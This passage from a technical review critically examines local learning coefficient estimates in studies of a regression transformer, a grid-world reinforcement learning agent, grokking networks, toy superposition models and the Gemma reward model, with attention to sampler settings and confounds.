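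For the regression transformer, Hessian measurements give direct evidence against overshooting as the main cause. Hoogland and colleagues measured the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue during training. From about 20,000 steps, curvature fell while the LLC estimate kept rising, and from about 120,000 steps, curvature rose while the estimate fell. Overshooting would have moved the estimate in the same direction as the curvature. The Hessian measurements also did not show three of the four stage boundaries.

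But these estimates reveal little about flat directions. With γ = 13.3 and nβ = 66.7, a direction whose curvature fell well below 0.2 would almost vanish from the estimate even if it never became degenerate (own calculation). The researchers suspect that the late drop partly reflects the normalization weights that went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. This insensitivity could mean true degeneracy or only very low curvature.

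Minibatch noise can distort a curve too, as in Cai's digit classifiers, where it hid a late rise.

### A reinforcement learning agent

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's. The test case is a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

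Agents typically went through three phases. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. The researchers identified the phases from the agents' choices in all 14,520 possible situations, without using the LLC. The table shows the LLC estimates for 25 training runs that differed only in their random seed.

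| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Towards the corner | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The estimates rose sharply when the regret dropped, as the theory predicts. The size of the weights grew steadily, so it cannot explain the jumps.

The study used a preconditioned sampler with nβ = 1000, γ = 200 and five chains of 6,000 steps, and aimed for chains long enough that their average regret converged. The LLC estimate can mislead here because regret has an upper limit. If the sampler disrupts an agent so badly that it acts almost at random, the average regret is about the same whatever the agent had learned. The estimate is then nβ × (a constant − regret at w*), which is just the regret curve turned upside down (own calculation).

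To check for this danger, the researchers tested whether the LLC estimate was a linear function of regret. They rejected a linear relationship using the 23 runs that passed through all three phases (p = 0.0001). The test doesn't rule out a curved relationship, but two other results make one less likely. During the last phase, the estimate gradually fell in every run although the regret hardly changed. They also repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where agents in the second and third phases both have zero regret. The transition between these phases was still often visible, though the estimates were much noisier. Neither result distinguishes degeneracy from sharpness.

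Ji and colleagues found an upside-down curve on Pythia-1B when they used the weakly confined chains that raised the loss almost to the level of random guessing. Across 154 training checkpoints, the strength of the response to sampling correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the model's loss before sampling. From step 2,000 onwards, assuming a constant loss after sampling explained only 18% of the variation in one version of the task and 49% in the other. The curve therefore contained some information beyond the loss, but the loss was its most visible feature.

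### Before and after grokking

Grokking is a delayed transition from memorizing the training examples to generalizing. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of all possible pairs. In the 168 runs that grokked, he estimated the LLC before and after the transition. He expected the logarithm of the time between memorizing and generalizing to depend linearly on the change in free energy, by analogy with chemical reaction rates.

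The fit was weak, but the slope was negative, which Lakkapragada counts as support for his hypothesis. However, his printed formula gives a positive slope if the inverse temperature is positive. Only his verbal version, which says that larger drops in free energy take longer, predicts a negative slope. Reaction speeds depend on the height of the barrier between the start and end states, not on the difference in free energy between them, and he leaves measuring the barrier to future work. When he repeated the test on 60 toy superposition networks, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

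The study includes LLC estimates only for runs that grokked, so they can't be compared with the other 332. It also used the same sampler settings before and after grokking (ε = 0.003, γ = 5 and 500 steps). If memorizing and generalizing solutions differ in sharpness, part of the measured change in LLC could come from the step size.

Two experiments on simpler models test the estimates. For linear networks with two layers and a bottleneck of width r, the estimates followed −0.43r² + 87r, apart from a constant, close to the exact −0.5r² + 100r. For polynomials with adjustable coefficients, the estimates were lower than theory predicts. A likely cause is that high powers of small inputs barely affect the output. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature along the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about 10⁻⁷, far too small to detect in 2,000 steps. With more coefficients than the 500 training examples,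 the training loss also becomes truly degenerate (own calculation). Lakkapragada argues instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different coefficients equivalent, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) took more care to make estimates before and after grokking comparable. For each task, it tried 25 combinations of step size and γ on checkpoints from before and after grokking. It accepted only settings with a Gelman–Rubin statistic of at most 1.10 at both checkpoints, then chose the one with the smallest relative variation at the worse checkpoint. Runs about nine times as long gave the same before-and-after ratios, within the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that moderately longer chains would not change the conclusion, although the Gelman–Rubin test can miss slow directions when all chains start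 at w*.

*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact learning coefficients for quadratic networks and reports that LLC curves follow the onset of generalization. Researchers can therefore compare the change in the LLC estimates with a theoretical value as well as with test accuracy.

### A control without a transition

If the LLC estimate changes when a network reorganizes, one should also check how much it changes when the network doesn't reorganize. A 2026 experiment made this check on toy superposition networks, which compress several sparse features into two dimensions. The expected transition was a late jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00.

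When the jump was clean, the LLC estimate at that point was consistently higher than at randomly chosen points in the same training run. But only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings had a clean jump. The network learned its features much earlier, at around step 700, whereas the higher LLC estimates coincided with the later jump.

The control used less sparse data (sparsity 0.3 instead of 0.7), on which the network keeps two features and undergoes no transition. Over the course of training, the LLC estimate still drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting.

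This is strong evidence that a change in the LLC estimate doesn't always mean a new circuit has formed. It doesn't refute the free energy theory, which allows λ to change without an abrupt transition. The change in data also complicates the comparison. Each feature is active in 70% of inputs at sparsity 0.3 but 30% at sparsity 0.7, so the loss may be steeper and the same sampler settings may produce different errors (own calculation).

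Neubauer and Assis tracked the loss and LLC estimate of such networks across a wide range of sparsities, starting from two kinds of initial weights. A range is a better control than a single alternative because it can show whether the estimate changes abruptly where transitions appear or gradually with the data.

### Interpreting and correcting models with covariances

Researchers can also use the covariances described earlier to predict how a network would respond to a broader change in its training data. Suppose that a small amount of new data changes the loss to loss + h × D, where D is the difference between the loss on the new data and the original loss. For small h, the local posterior average of any quantity then changes by

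−nβ × h × covariance of that quantity with D.

The response per unit of h is called a susceptibility. Baker, Wang and colleagues applied this idea to small language models in 2025. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* explains that their susceptibilities measure how an LLC restricted to one part of the network would respond to a slight change in the data. Comparing the responses of different attention heads can suggest which kinds of text each one handles.

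A technique called patterning reverses the calculation: it starts with a desired change in behaviour and looks for the change in training data that should produce it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied it to the Gemma reward model, using the very strong pull described earlier, to find training pairs that contributed to the model's errors.

Retraining a model on the adjusted data tests such predictions. If the errors decrease, the covariances must have been useful for choosing the data, but they need not have been accurate. Multiplying all of them by the same factor would leave the ranking of the training pairs unchanged, so lower errors are little evidence that their absolute size is right. Individual covariances can also be noisy. Even if the 400 draws recorded on the Gemma model were fully independent, a correlation near zero would have a random error of about 0.05 (own calculation).

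Success also doesn't show that the sampler explored the loss landscape. When the pull outweighs the loss in nearly every direction, the weights spread almost equally in all directions, and the covariance of two losses is approximately

(gradient of loss 1 · gradient of loss 2)/γ.

This depends only on the gradients at w* (own calculation). A sampler with such a strong pull can therefore identify useful training data without measuring curvature or degeneracy. Comparing its rankings with rankings computed from the gradients alone would show how much the sampling added.
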